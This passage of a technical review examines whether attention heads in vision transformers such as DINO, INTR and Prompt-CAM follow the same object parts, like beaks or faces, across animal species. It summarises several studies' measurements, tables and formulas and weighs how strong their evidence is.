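Both terms start from a random box in the training photograph. For the first, the teacher network receives only the crop inside the box. The student receives the whole photograph, but only the heads in its last layer that attend most to the box remain active. The outputs of the other heads are set to zero, and those of the $h_{\text{on}}$ active heads out of $h$ are multiplied by $h/h_{\text{on}}$ to compensate. Training the student to match the teacher encourages the active heads to carry information about the box's contents. For the second term, the teacher receives the photograph with the box masked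 out, and the student keeps the heads that attend to the area outside the box.

With both terms, different heads favoured different areas of the frame on average, and in the example photograph several heads each attended mainly to one doughnut. The combined attention map also separated foreground from background better, and its overlap with the true outlines rose from 63.7 to 67.3 percent on ImageNet photographs. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy fell slightly, from 81.7 to 80.3 percent.

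The experiment shows that the training objective can give heads a preferred location, which makes them easy to mistake for part heads. For example, a head that attends mostly to the upper left of the frame will often attend to the face of an animal that faces left. Comparing a head's attention with its average attention map is therefore particularly important in models trained this way.

### Colours on a terrier

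A stronger claim is that different heads attend more to different parts of the same animal. The usual 14 by 14 grid of attention weights is often too coarse to show this. Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, developed SeeFine, a method that produces one attention weight per pixel without changing the trained model's parameters.

SeeFine uses the standard grid of patches and every shifted version of it, moving the grid one pixel at a time across and down. For 16-pixel patches, this makes 256 grids. Each patch attends only to patches in its own grid and to a single [CLS] token shared by all the grids. The [CLS] token attends to the patches in every grid, 256 times as many as usual, which would reduce its attention to itself. SeeFine therefore adds the logarithm of 256 to the token's score for itself, which preserves its usual share of attention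 when all scores are equal. Interleaving the grids produces the fine map. Each weight still describes a full 16 by 16 patch around its pixel, so SeeFine samples the image more densely but doesn't make the patches smaller.

Kubaty and colleagues applied this to the last layer of the small DINO model, which has six heads. One figure shows a tiger, a giraffe and a Yorkshire terrier, with each pixel coloured by which of heads 1 to 4 attends to it most. According to the caption, the colours on the terrier "appear to separate face, fur, whiskers and especially ears".

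This is suggestive, but it is only one photograph, and the colouring exaggerates the differences between heads. Kubaty and colleagues first divide each head's weights by a value near that head's own maximum. They then give each pixel the colour of the head with the highest scaled weight there, however small its lead. Two heads with almost identical maps could therefore still divide the dog into two sharply bounded regions.

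### Bird parts, head by head

The same study has much stronger evidence in a table where Kubaty and colleagues score each of the six heads on the 15 marked points of the CUB birds. They used all 5,794 test photographs, which had 66,567 visible points after cropping. For each head, they took the 10% of patches with the highest [CLS] attention (about 20 of 196) and counted how often a marked point fell in one of them. The percentages below are for the ordinary 14 by 14 maps and cover ten of the 15 points.

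| Point on the bird | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 98 | 42 | 42 | 95 | 92 | 55 |
| Beak | 93 | 19 | 31 | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| Crown | 86 | 37 | 33 | 72 | 69 | 32 |
| Throat | 95 | 27 | 42 | 82 | 59 | 34 |
| Breast | 81 | 58 | 69 | 31 | 45 | 33 |
| Belly | 50 | 60 | 70 | 22 | 44 | 48 |
| Back | 31 | 53 | 32 | 18 | 31 | 30 |
| Left wing | 44 | 83 | 71 | 31 | 49 | 46 |
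| Left leg | 14 | 14 | 15 | 82 | 43 | 44 |
| Tail | 23 | 45 | 53 | 75 | 44 | 41 |
| All 15 points | 65 | 41 | 42 | 63 | 56 | 41 |

Twenty patches chosen at random would catch about 10 percent of the points. A head that attends evenly to a bird covering 50 patches would catch about 40 percent of the points on each part, which is close to the overall scores of heads 2, 3 and 6. The differences between rows are therefore the evidence that heads prefer certain parts.

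Head 1 follows the bird's head, covering 98 percent of left eyes but only 14 percent of left legs. The table can't show whether it responds to the eye in particular, because on a small bird the eye, beak, crown and throat may all lie within a few patches of one another. The scoring rule probably also inflates head 1's figure for the breast. If the bird's head fills only 5 patches, the other 15 of the 20 must fall elsewhere, likely on the nearest parts of the body.

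Head 2 mostly attends to wings, while head 3 attends to the wings, breast and belly about equally often. Head 4 attends to the beak, eyes, legs and tail but mostly misses the belly and back. It may respond to something these extremities share, such as thin shapes that stand out against the background, or to several separate features. A researcher who looked only at its score for legs would mistake it for a leg head.

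Kubaty and colleagues did not adjust the scores for the parts' area or position in the frame. Area matters less than usual here because each part is a single point, although points on a large wing still have more attended patches around them than points on a thin leg. The belly is usually closer to the middle of a bird than the beak, legs or tail, so a preference for the centre of the frame would produce roughly the opposite of head 4's pattern. Head 1 is harder to judge without a baseline, but the birds face both ways and sit at different heights, so a fixed set of 20 patches would be unlikely to contain the eye in 98 percent of photographs.

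The table combines all 200 categories, but a very high score limits how much they can differ. Head 1 misses only about 2 percent of left eyes, so if each category has about the same number of visible left eyes, the head can fail completely in at most about five categories. This is good evidence that it is consistent across bird categories. The limit is much looser for head 4, because the 18 percent of left legs it misses could include every left leg in 36 categories.

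SeeFine's finer maps mostly raise these figures, especially for small parts. Head 4's score for left legs rises from 82 to 91 percent, and head 5's score for beaks from 80 to 92. Recall per photograph for the average of the six heads' maps rises from 63.5 to 70.8 percent. Two other ways of sampling patches more densely reach 70.7 and 71.3 percent, so most of the gain comes from dense sampling rather than anything specific to SeeFine. Measurements on the ordinary grid may therefore underestimate how well heads follow beaks and legs.

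All the animals in the table are birds. The terrier, tiger and giraffe pictures show the same six heads, so scoring these heads on marked points on mammals would directly test whether head 1 also follows a dog's face.

### Faces of people and other animals

*Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (2025) covers the widest range of animals, in a study that began with human eye movements. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa trained 36 small vision transformers on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, using class labels for half the models and DINO for the other half. The models had 4, 8 or 12 layers, with six trained separately for each combination of depth and method.

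One study showed the models a 77-second video frame by frame, took the peak of each head's [CLS] attention map as its gaze point, and compared these points with the recorded gaze of 104 people who had watched the same video. Gaze points from the five best heads of the 12-layer DINO models were about as close to the typical viewer's gaze as those of adults without autism were ($p = 0.10$ for a difference). Those from heads in the label-trained models were considerably further away.

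Yamamoto and colleagues compared DINO heads from the two layers whose attention was closest to human gaze, which were layers 7 and 8 in the 8-layer models and layers 9 and 10 in the 12-layer models. This gave 144 heads from 12 models. They sorted the heads by the similarity of their attention maps on the video into three groups, the number that had the most support among 24 statistical criteria. One group of 24 heads (17 percent) concentrated on key points such as the main character's face. Another group of 92 (64 percent) covered whole figures with sharp outlines, and the remaining 28 (19 percent) attended mainly to the background.

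The face group averages two heads per model across 12 separately trained networks. This gives some support to the strongest claim, that a similar head appears again after retraining, though some of the networks could still have none.

Yamamoto and colleagues measured how often the peaks fell on faces. For a peak at distance $d_i$ from target $i$, such as an eye or the mouth, they computed

$$\tilde{\omega}_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2 \cdot 30^2}\right), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tilde{\omega}_i}{\max\bigl(1, \sum_j \tilde{\omega}_j\bigr)}$$

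with distances in pixels, and added up the $\omega_i$ of the targets on the face. On 571 video frames the median score of the face heads was 92 percent, against 65 percent for adults without autism. Their peaks went to both the eyes (42 percent) and the mouth (32 percent), so these heads seem to follow the face as a whole.

Yamamoto and colleagues then tested the same heads on 875 photographs of animals from the ImageNet validation set, which the models had not trained on. Annotators had already marked the eyes, and the team marked the mouths. The face heads reached a median of 85 percent. Across all 144 heads, scores on human and animal faces had a correlation of 0.75.

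Yamamoto and colleagues grouped the heads using videos of people, then scored the same groups on other animals. This is a strong test because a head that attended to human faces only by chance, or because of human skin or hair, would have scored poorly on the animals.

The score is lenient, however. A peak 30 pixels from both an eye and the mouth gets 0.61 for each, which adds up to more than 1 and so counts as a full hit on the face. The photographs were 256 pixels wide, and a small bird's head may be no more than 30 pixels across, so a peak on its neck could count as a full hit. The score also doesn't account for the rest of the map, and the study has no centre-of-image baseline for the animal photographs.

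The 85 percent figure also combines all the animals. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so dogs and other mammals may account for much of the average. The remaining 15 percent is about 130 photographs, enough to include failures on all the fish or all the reptiles. For individual species, Yamamoto and colleagues provide pictures. One figure shows the same head, from one of the 8-layer models, attending to the faces of a tabby cat, a macaque, an elephant, a sea lion, a bunting, a goldfish, a Komodo dragon and a rhinoceros beetle, with one photograph of each. Outside birds, the claim that a pretrained head follows the same part across species rests mostly on example images like these.

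Yamamoto and colleagues also showed the models artificial displays in which one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation, and the face heads attended to the odd item. They attended even to a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching. These heads may therefore respond to whatever stands out most within a figure, which in a photograph of an animal is often the face, rather than to faces specifically. Testing them on photographs in which another part stands out more, such as a peacock with its tail spread, would help to show which explanation is right.

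### Label-free training and class labels

The models of Yamamoto and colleagues allow the cleanest comparison of training methods because they shared the same architecture, training images and number of passes through those images. DINO heads were closer to human gaze than label-trained heads in all nine comparisons between models of different depths. In example frames, the label-trained heads' attention spread over faces, bodies and other areas, while the DINO heads focused on the same face. But a head can match human gaze without following a part, and the three groups come from DINO models only, so the study does not establish how many face heads label training produces.

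The repeating patterns in the late-layer maps of Walmer and colleagues also suggest that label-trained models have few, if any, part heads in those layers. Their other measurements show that these models still represent parts well. They averaged the patch vectors within each outlined part in PartImageNet, grouped the averages automatically, and checked how often a group contained a single kind of part. The label-trained model did best, followed closely by DINO and MoCo, and CLIP did worse than all three.

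They also tested whether patch vectors could match a marked point on one object, such as an animal's ear, to the same point on another object of the same category. A match counted as correct if it was within a tenth of the image's longer side from the true point. CLIP matched 30.7 percent of points correctly, the label-trained model 28.6 percent, DINO 28.3 percent and MAE 22.7 percent, against 1.3 percent for random vectors. Each model's figure comes from its best layer, which was layer 8 or 9 for the first three. So a label-trained model may have information about parts even if its late attention maps don't show them clearly.

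The contrast between models trained with and without labels is less clear in newer models. Nozawa and colleagues compared average attention maps from DeiT III, which learns from class labels, with those from CLIP and DINOv2. They found isolated peaks unrelated to the objects in all three, and clearer maps only in the version of DINOv2 with registers. Training without labels is therefore not enough to produce readable maps.

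The index of He, Li and colleagues shows no clear advantage for label-free training either. SigLIP2, which learns from images paired with text, scored 0.638, between DINOv2 (0.626) and DINOv3 (0.642). Scores differed more by type of attention, averaging 0.631 for the 11 encoders in which every patch can attend to every other and 0.585 for the five that mostly restrict attention to small windows, with no overlap between the groups. The encoders also differ in size and training data, and the index covers only objects, so it can't rule out an advantage of label-free training for parts.

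The best evidence for label-free training is that it produced more focused [CLS] attention in otherwise identical small models. Repeating the bird table for a label-trained model of the same size could show whether label-free training also produces more part heads. The test should include the middle layers, since using only the last layer puts label-trained models at a disadvantage.

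## Heads that specialise after further training

The attention heads described so far belong to models trained on broad collections of photographs. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set, such as photographs of birds. Bird species have mostly the same parts, so a model that learns to tell them apart has to pick up small differences in the beak, breast or wing. Learning these differences could turn loosely focused heads into heads that follow specific parts.

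### Birds and cars before and after fine-tuning

An appendix to *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test of whether heads follow the same object parts across categories. The paper studies how to group photographs by category when only some of the categories have labelled examples. The researchers treated 100 of the 200 CUB bird species as "old" and labelled half of their training photographs, about 1,500 images. The remaining 4,500 images had no labels and included the rest of the old species' photographs and all those of the 100 "new" species. The researchers split 196 kinds of car in the same way, into 98 old and 98 new.

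Vaze and colleagues started from the base-size DINO model and retrained only the last of its 12 layers, once for birds and once for cars. The training pulls together the vectors of images that belong together and pushes the others apart. Let $u_i$ and $u_i'$ be vectors computed from the final [CLS] token for two randomly altered versions of photograph $i$. Every photograph, labelled or not, contributes the loss

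$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u_i'/\tau}}{\sum_{n \neq i} e^{u_i \cdot u_n/\tau}}$$

where $n$ runs over the other images in the same training batch and $\tau$ sets how strongly near matches count. Labelled photographs contribute a second loss of the same form, with the vectors of other photographs of the same category in place of $u_i'$. The first loss has a weight of 0.65 and the second 0.35. Neither contains any information about where parts are.

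The fine-tuned model correctly grouped 48.7 percent of the photographs of new bird species, compared with 32.1 percent for plain clustering of the original DINO vectors. To see what had changed, Vaze and colleagues plotted the last layer's [CLS] attention for three heads per dataset, keeping each head fixed across all the photographs.

In the original DINO model, one attention head generally focused on birds' heads and another often focused on car wheels, but overall there was "relatively little semantic consistency" in what a given head attended to. After fine-tuning, the three attention heads shown for birds followed the beak, the head and the belly, and those shown for cars followed the windshield, the headlight and the wheelhouse (the arch around the wheel). The attention heads followed these parts in both old and new categories, and changes in pose and scale made little difference.

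In one photograph where the wheelhouse was out of sight, the wheelhouse head attended to miscellaneous regions of the car. This failure is what one would expect from a head that responds to wheelhouses, because its attention weights must sum to one even when no wheelhouse is visible.

All of this evidence is a grid of example pictures. Vaze and colleagues chose the three of the layer's 12 heads with the most focused attention, and they mention that they couldn't interpret the maps of some of the others. They don't say whether they show the same heads before and after fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the pictures whether any single head changed its role. They also didn't count how often a head attended to its part. The CUB photographs already have marked points for the beak, crown and belly, so anyone with the fine-tuned model could count this for the new species.

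The "new" species are still birds, and their photographs were in the unlabelled training data. Some of these species may also have been in the ImageNet data used to train the original DINO. If the pictures are typical, a fine-tuned head can follow the beak across many bird species, including unlabelled ones, but the pictures don't show whether it would also follow a dog's muzzle. Comparing the bird and car heads wouldn't show whether one head works across categories either, because they come from two separately fine-tuned models.

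Because the first 11 layers stayed fixed during fine-tuning, the last layer received the same patch vectors before and after. The information that distinguishes a beak patch from a belly patch was therefore already in the pretrained model's vectors, and fine-tuning changed only how the last layer's heads use it.

### Parts and traits

A head that becomes useful for telling species apart may follow a trait rather than a part. Many species share a part such as the wing, while a trait, such as the red patch on the wing of the red-winged blackbird, marks one species or a few. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, call such a trait an attribute and describe it as a part combined with a property, for instance a wing with a certain pattern.

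As with the robin's orange breast earlier, photographs of one species can't show whether a head follows a part or a colour. On red-winged blackbirds, a head that follows wings and a head that follows red patches produce almost the same attention maps.

Paul and colleagues built a classifier called INTR to display traits. A convolutional network followed by transformer layers turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, about 25 by 38 for a typical CUB image. The model learns one query per class, so 200 for the CUB birds. In each of six further layers, the class queries exchange information with one another and then attend to the grid through eight heads. The model then compares each class's final vector with a single learned vector $w$, shared by all classes, and predicts the class whose vector matches best. Plotting the last layer's attention for the predicted class gives eight maps, one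 per head.

The shared vector is what ties the prediction to the attention. In a simplified version with one layer and one head, let $\alpha_n^{(c)}$ be the weight that the query of class $c$ gives to grid position $n$, and $v_n$ the value there. The score of the class is

$$s_c = w \cdot \sum_n \alpha_n^{(c)} v_n = \sum_n \alpha_n^{(c)} \, (w \cdot v_n)$$

The numbers $w \cdot v_n$ are the same for all classes, so one class can outscore another only by attending to different places. Suppose they are 3 for a red wing patch, 1 for the bird's head and 1 for its tail. If the blackbird query gives these places weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is 2.6. A cowbird query with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 1.2, and the model predicts a blackbird. An ordinary classifier has a separate vector for each class and can be right even when its attention is uninformative. (The full model has further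 steps that the formula leaves out, so its attention is not as strictly tied to the prediction as this.)

Paul and colleagues also removed the position information from the keys in these layers, because they found it made the queries attend to particular grid locations. This is a practical example of attention to position looking like attention to content, and removing the information makes position a less likely explanation of INTR's maps.

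*PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to pretrained vision transformers such as DINO, whereas INTR is not a plain vision transformer. It adds one learned token per class to the input of the last layer. These tokens attend to the patches through the layer's existing heads, as [CLS] does, and a shared vector turns each token's output into a class score, as in INTR. Additional learned tokens in the earlier layers adapt the model to the dataset but do not represent classes. Training adjusts only the added tokens and the shared vector and leaves the pretrained parameters frozen, while INTR's training changes the whole network. With the base-size DINO model, each class has 12 attention maps, one per head.

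When Chowdhury and colleagues also put the class tokens into earlier layers, the attention maps spread out over the bird and accuracy fell. In their red-winged blackbird example, attention is tightest on the red patch when the class tokens enter only at the last layer.

To find which maps matter for a photograph, they replace each head's attention weights in turn with equal weights for all patches and recompute the score of the correct class. They discard the head whose replacement lowers the score least, then repeat until the prediction changes. For most CUB species, about four of the 12 heads are critical.

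### How well the maps show traits

Chowdhury and colleagues showed the resulting maps to 35 people who did not know the method. The participants saw the top maps for one photograph each of a cardinal, a painted bunting, a rose-breasted grosbeak and a red-faced cormorant, and ticked the listed traits that the maps seemed to highlight. On average they recognised 60.49 percent of the traits, against 39.14 percent for TesNet and 30.39 percent for ProtoConcepts, two earlier methods. In a similar test with seven people and 20 photographs, the average was 74.7 percent for INTR and 42.2 percent for another method, ProtoPFormer.

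The newer methods do better in these comparisons, but the tests count only hits. People can tick many traits when a map covers half the bird, and neither study reports how often they would tick traits unrelated to the map. The sample is also small, with only four species, most of which have conspicuous colours.

Two automatic scores measure whether a map marks the areas that matter for the prediction. The deletion score is the average probability of the class as areas are removed, starting with the most strongly marked, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average as the areas are added back in the same order, so higher is better. On CUB photographs, Prompt-CAM scored 0.61 for insertion and 0.09 for deletion. Grad-CAM, a standard method that computes a heat map from a classifier's gradients, scored 0.52 and 0.16.

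Part of that difference may come from the classifiers, because the Grad-CAM maps explain a different classifier, a linear one on top of DINO. Paul and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating all the maps with one shared classifier. In that evaluation, INTR scored 0.786 and 0.01, against 0.61 and 0.31 for Grad-CAM. Good scores mean that the maps find areas relevant to the species, but the scores would be just as good if a head marked the wing on one bird and the throat on the next.

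Editing a photograph is a clearer test of whether a head follows a part or a trait. Chowdhury and colleagues removed the red patch from the wing of a red-winged blackbird. The maps no longer highlighted the place where the patch had been, and the model predicted a bronzed cowbird. The wing remained, so a head that followed wings should still have attended to it. In this picture, at least, attention depended on the trait rather than the part.

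The blackbird edit is a single example, but Paul and colleagues had already made similar edits to 30 photographs for INTR, ten from each of three species. For example, they turned the wings and tail of a scarlet tanager red, which made it resemble a summer tanager. The prediction changed for 29 of the 30 photographs. Neither study reports edits of equal size to an unimportant area, which would show how much of the effect comes from editing any part of the picture.

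Relying on visible traits lowers Prompt-CAM's accuracy. It identified 71.9 percent of CUB birds correctly, while a linear classifier on the same frozen DINO model reached 78.6 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the additional errors often involved birds whose distinctive trait was hidden or badly lit, and they suggest that the linear classifier identifies these birds by body shape and background.

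### The same head on different species

The best-known pictures from Prompt-CAM show the top four attention maps for photographs from eight datasets, including dogs, moths, flowers and cars. According to the caption, the top heads may vary from image to image, so the first map in one row can come from head 3 and the first map in the next from head 11. The pictures therefore don't show whether a fixed head follows the same part across these categories, and the corresponding INTR figure has the same limitation.

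Some other figures do keep the head fixed. The supplement to *PROMPT-CAM* shows the two most important heads for each of three bird species:

| Species | Heads | What the maps highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow-breasted chat | 6 and 10 | yellow breast, lower belly |
| Cardinal | 9 and 10 | black pattern on the face, red belly |
| Red-faced cormorant | 6 and 9 | red head, shape of the neck |

Attention head 10 stays on the bird's underside in both species where this attention head matters, and attention head 9 stays on the bird's head or neck. Attention head 6 moves from the chat's underside to the cormorant's head or neck. These few examples are weak evidence either way, but they show that not every attention head keeps to the same part across species.

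INTR's figures are even less consistent. Attention head 4 highlights the tail pattern of the painted bunting, the belly of two kinds of gull, and the colours of the bird's head in a comparison of an albatross, a finch and a hummingbird. If the figures all show the same trained model with its heads in the same order, head 4 doesn't follow one part across species.

Paul and colleagues applied one query, that of Heermann's gull, to both gull species. Heads 1 to 4 attended to the back, breast, tail and belly on both birds. Head 8 attended to the red, black-tipped bill of Heermann's gull but not the yellow, ringed bill of the ring-billed gull. So most of the heads described kept their part when the query stayed the same, at least between two similar birds. In both systems, an attention map depends on both the head and the class query, and each species has its own query. If a head attends to a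 different part on another species, the change of query may be the reason, so the difference is not evidence against part heads in the ordinary sense, which concerns the [CLS] token.

For comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues also plotted the ordinary [CLS] attention of the frozen DINO model. They describe its heads as attending to the same body parts on a yellow-headed blackbird and a Scott's oriole, including the tail, head, back, breast and leg, while one head attends to the surroundings. They consider this a shortcoming, because maps that show the same parts on every bird don't reveal what makes a species distinctive, but for the question of part heads these maps are the more interesting half of the figure.

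It also seems to conflict with what Vaze and colleagues saw. Both teams looked at the last layer of the base-size DINO model, but one found little consistency and the other found heads that keep to the same parts. They may differ because they chose different heads and photographs. In the bird table for the small DINO model, described earlier, one head covers almost every eye, while another covers beaks, legs and tails. A few pictures of the first would suggest a part head, while a few of the second would suggest a head without a stable preference. Fine-tuning may therefore have added less consistency than the before-and-after pictures suggest, and measuring how much it added would require a count on the same photographs.

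### Models told where the parts are

Some newer systems are explicitly trained to identify parts. Dias Ribeiro Neto, Chaumont and colleagues built PAW-ViT to recognise individual tigers and yaks (*An improved architecture for part-based animal re-identification through semantic segmentation distillation*). It replaces the [CLS] token with one token per body part and one for the background. Existing pose-estimation and segmentation programs produce rough outlines of the parts, and the training rewards each token for matching its outline.

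The matching happens in a small extra attention step used only during training. This step has 12 heads, but PAW-ViT averages their maps to make them all concentrate on the same region. Each part is therefore tied to a token rather than to a particular head. The tiger model has five parts (head, body, tail, front legs and hind legs), while the yak model has four, because a yak's tail lies almost against its body. Dias Ribeiro Neto and colleagues trained the two models separately, so the results don't show whether a token for tigers' heads would also match yaks' heads.

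PAW-ViT did better than an ordinary vision transformer trained on the same tigers, but the outlines account for little of the gain. Adding them raised the retrieval score (out of 100) from 87.4 to 87.7 for photographs from the same camera and from 63.5 to 64.4 across cameras. Other parts of the training contributed more in the same-camera test. The system also learns its teacher's mistakes. The rough outlines become unreliable in unusual poses, and someone has to choose the number of parts in advance.

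*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) tests a bird classification model that is given the names of parts but no help in finding them. The model combines a frozen DINOv3 with 12 learned queries, each named after a part such as the beak, wing or tail. It first predicts 312 attributes from the CUB dataset, then predicts the species from these attributes alone. A fixed table assigns each attribute to a query, so the model can predict wing colour using only what the wing query has collected. Each query has a single attention head and so produces one attention map.

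Two mechanisms can guide the queries. A bias favours a region of the frame, starting at the part's average position, and can shift during training. An alignment loss pulls the centre of a query's attention towards the marked point in photographs that have one. Ramachandram scored the result with the pointing test, allowing a distance of one patch from the marked point. On a grid of 32 by 32 patches, a random choice would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

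With neither mechanism, the queries hit their named part 2.9 percent of the time. The bias alone raised this to 8.0 percent. The alignment loss made most of the difference, even with very few marked photographs:

| Photographs with marked points | Hits on the named part (%) | Species identified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| 27 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 54 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| 539 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
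| 5,394 (all) | 70.4 | 88.9 |

The last column changes little, while the middle column rises almost ninefold. A model can therefore identify birds well, and even have a component called "wing", without attending to the wing, so high accuracy after fine-tuning is no evidence that it attends to the right parts.

Ramachandram attributes the score of 2.9 percent, obtained with neither mechanism, to a symmetry. If any query may cover any part, exchanging two queries leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine which query should attend to the beak. The symmetry can't be complete, because the fixed table already gives each query its own attributes. The bias breaks the symmetry by starting each query in a different region, but most queries still miss their named part. A point Ramachandram makes about ordinary models of this type may explain why. Attributes and species are strongly correlated,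 so a patch on the wing may be enough to predict the colour of the throat, and moving the throat query to the throat would then reduce the loss very little.

### Whether named parts arise unaided

The score of 8.0 percent does not necessarily contradict the heads for beaks and bellies that Vaze and colleagues found without any location labels, because the two studies tested different things. In Ramachandram's test, a query named "wing" in advance must land on the wing. If it landed on the tail in every photograph, it would be perfectly consistent and still fail. Vaze and colleagues looked at the maps before naming the heads, so a head could be named after whatever part it happened to follow.

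Ramachandram's experiment with automatically discovered parts comes closer to the second procedure. Ramachandram groups similar patches, matches the groups to named parts using a small set of marked photographs, and trains the queries on the groups' locations. The queries then hit the named part 10.8 percent of the time in one version and 21.4 percent in another, which also separated the bird from the background more tightly. The groups formed without location labels and recurred from image to image, but only some matched parts that people name. Others corresponded to branches or fences.

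However, 27 photographs could hardly teach a model from scratch what a beak or a throat looks like across 200 species. Since training on them succeeded, the frozen DINOv3 vectors must already distinguish the parts well enough for a query to find them after a few examples. This agrees with what the frozen layers imply in the experiment of Vaze and colleagues. But a particular query doesn't reliably become assigned to a particular named part unaided.

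A fairer test of whether queries follow parts without help would take the 12 queries trained without alignment, find the part each one hits most often on half of the species, and score it for that part on the other half. High scores would mean that the queries follow parts but had been matched to the wrong part names, while low scores would mean that they don't follow parts consistently.

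## Why one head could follow a part across species

A trained attention head uses the same matrices for every image, so it has no separate rules for dogs and birds. If it attends to the heads of both animals, patches on a dog's head and a bird's head must both receive high attention scores. The formula for the score shows how similar the two kinds of patch have to be, and several studies have measured how similar they are.

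### The score term by term

Suppose that the vector of patch $j$ is a sum of five vectors:

$$z_j = \mu + p_j + c_j + \ell_j + r_j$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average over all patches and images. The part vector $p_j$ depends on which part the patch shows, the category vector $c_j$ depends on the kind of animal, and the position vector $\ell_j$ depends on the patch's place in the grid. The remainder $r_j$ contains everything else, such as lighting and pose. This sum is a simplifying assumption, because nothing in training forces a model to store these kinds of information separately.

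Let $q$ be the [CLS] token's query. The score of patch $j$ is $q \cdot (z_j W_K)/\sqrt{d}$. Merging the query and the key matrix into a single vector, $g = q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d}$, turns the score into one dot product, which splits into one number per term:

$$s_j = g \cdot z_j = g\cdot\mu + g\cdot p_j + g\cdot c_j + g\cdot \ell_j + g\cdot r_j$$

For a given query, then, the score that the attention head gives a patch depends only on the patch's component along one direction, $g$. Two patches with the same component along $g$ get the same score, even if they differ greatly in directions orthogonal to it.

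Since only differences between scores matter, the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{a_j}{a_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

The number $g\cdot\mu$ is part of every score, so it cancels. The category term also cancels if every patch in a photograph of a dog, including the background, has the same category vector. If only the patches on the dog have that vector, the term shifts weight between the dog and the background but doesn't change the ratio of the weight on the dog's head to the weight on its legs. The term matters for part heads only if it differs by part, for instance if being a bird changes the vector of a head patch but not that of a leg patch. Statisticians call this an interaction between part and category.

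For example, three patches might show an animal's head, a leg and some background. For a dog, the patches score 3, 1 and 0. For a bird, an interaction lowers the head patch's score by 2.

| Patch | Score (dog) | Weight (dog) | Score (bird) | Weight (bird) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's head | 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Leg | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Background | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |

The attention head gives much more weight to the dog's head than to its other parts, but it weights the bird's head and leg equally, so the specialisation does not carry over to the bird.

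Adding 2 to the dog's scores for the head and leg patches, but not the background, would give weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The head patch would still have 7.4 times the weight of the leg patch. If the bird's head patch scored only 1 lower instead of 2, its weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the preference would be weaker but still clear. In this example, the preference carries over to a new species as long as the interaction lowers the head patch's score by less than 2, the gap between the dog's head and leg scores.

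The position term can also undo a preference. If $g\cdot\ell_j$ is large in the upper half of the frame, an attention head that follows the faces of standing horses may lose them when the horses graze. (The formula fits models that add a position vector to each patch. In DINOv3, position affects the score differently, as described earlier.)

### A query that changes with the image

Because the [CLS] token gathers information from the patches, its query in later layers, and therefore $g$, differs between a dog and a bird. Even if the two animals had identical part vectors, the attention head could attend more to the head on one and to the legs on the other.

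The changing query allows another possibility. Information about dogs in the query could match the keys of dogs' heads, while information about birds matches the keys of birds' heads. The attention head would then follow the animal's head in both species, even though its keys capture nothing that the dog and bird patches have in common. This would work like a lookup table with one entry per kind of animal.

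Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, developed a way to examine such pairings. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, to the product of the query and key matrices. The dot product of the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ then becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_n (z_i \cdot u_n)\,\sigma_n\,(z_j \cdot v_n)$$

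Each piece, or mode, pairs a direction $u_n$ in the attending token with a direction $v_n$ in the attended one, and $\sigma_n$ is its strength. An attention head in a base-size model has at most 64 modes. It could follow animals' heads across species with a single mode whose $v_n$ is common to all of them. A lookup table would need a separate mode for each kind of animal, so it would run out of independent modes long before it covered ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and it would have no entry for a species the model had never seen. Testing an attention head on such species is therefore a good way to tell whether it uses a shared direction or a lookup table.

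Pan and colleagues describe many modes as interpretable, including some that connect parts of the same object. Their evidence is pictures of individual modes, such as one from head 9 in layer 8 of DINO. They did measure whether patches attend to similar or dissimilar things, using 2,001 photographs that each show a group of similar objects and one that differs. In most of the 16 models they tested, patches in early layers attended mainly to objects of their own kind, while patches in deeper layers attended more to other objects and the background. Likewise, each mode's $u_n$ and $v_n$ pointed in similar directions in early layers and less so later, although in DINO and some other models the similarity rose again in the last few layers.

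The photographs test shows that heads can match a token's query with patches that don't resemble that token. A part head needs this ability because the [CLS] token represents the whole image, and the part is only a small piece of it. However, the test used patches as queries, so it didn't directly measure the [CLS] token's attention.

A head also sums all its modes, so one head may match several parts. This could explain why the head in the small DINO model covered beaks, legs and tails in the bird table, although nobody has broken that head down into modes.

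### How far position and content separate

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures part of the five-term sum by splitting each patch vector into the overall average, a position effect and a content residual. The position effect is the average vector at one place in the grid over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, minus the overall average. The content residual is what remains, so it combines the part, category and remainder terms.

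As a check, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* tests whether a linear classifier can tell where in the grid a patch was. The classifier succeeds almost every time with the full vectors from the early layers, and about 20 percent of the time with those from the deepest. It does no better than chance with the content residual, but the subtraction almost guarantees that result because it gives every place in the grid the same average vector. A linear classifier then can't tell the places apart, even if some information about position remains in another form.

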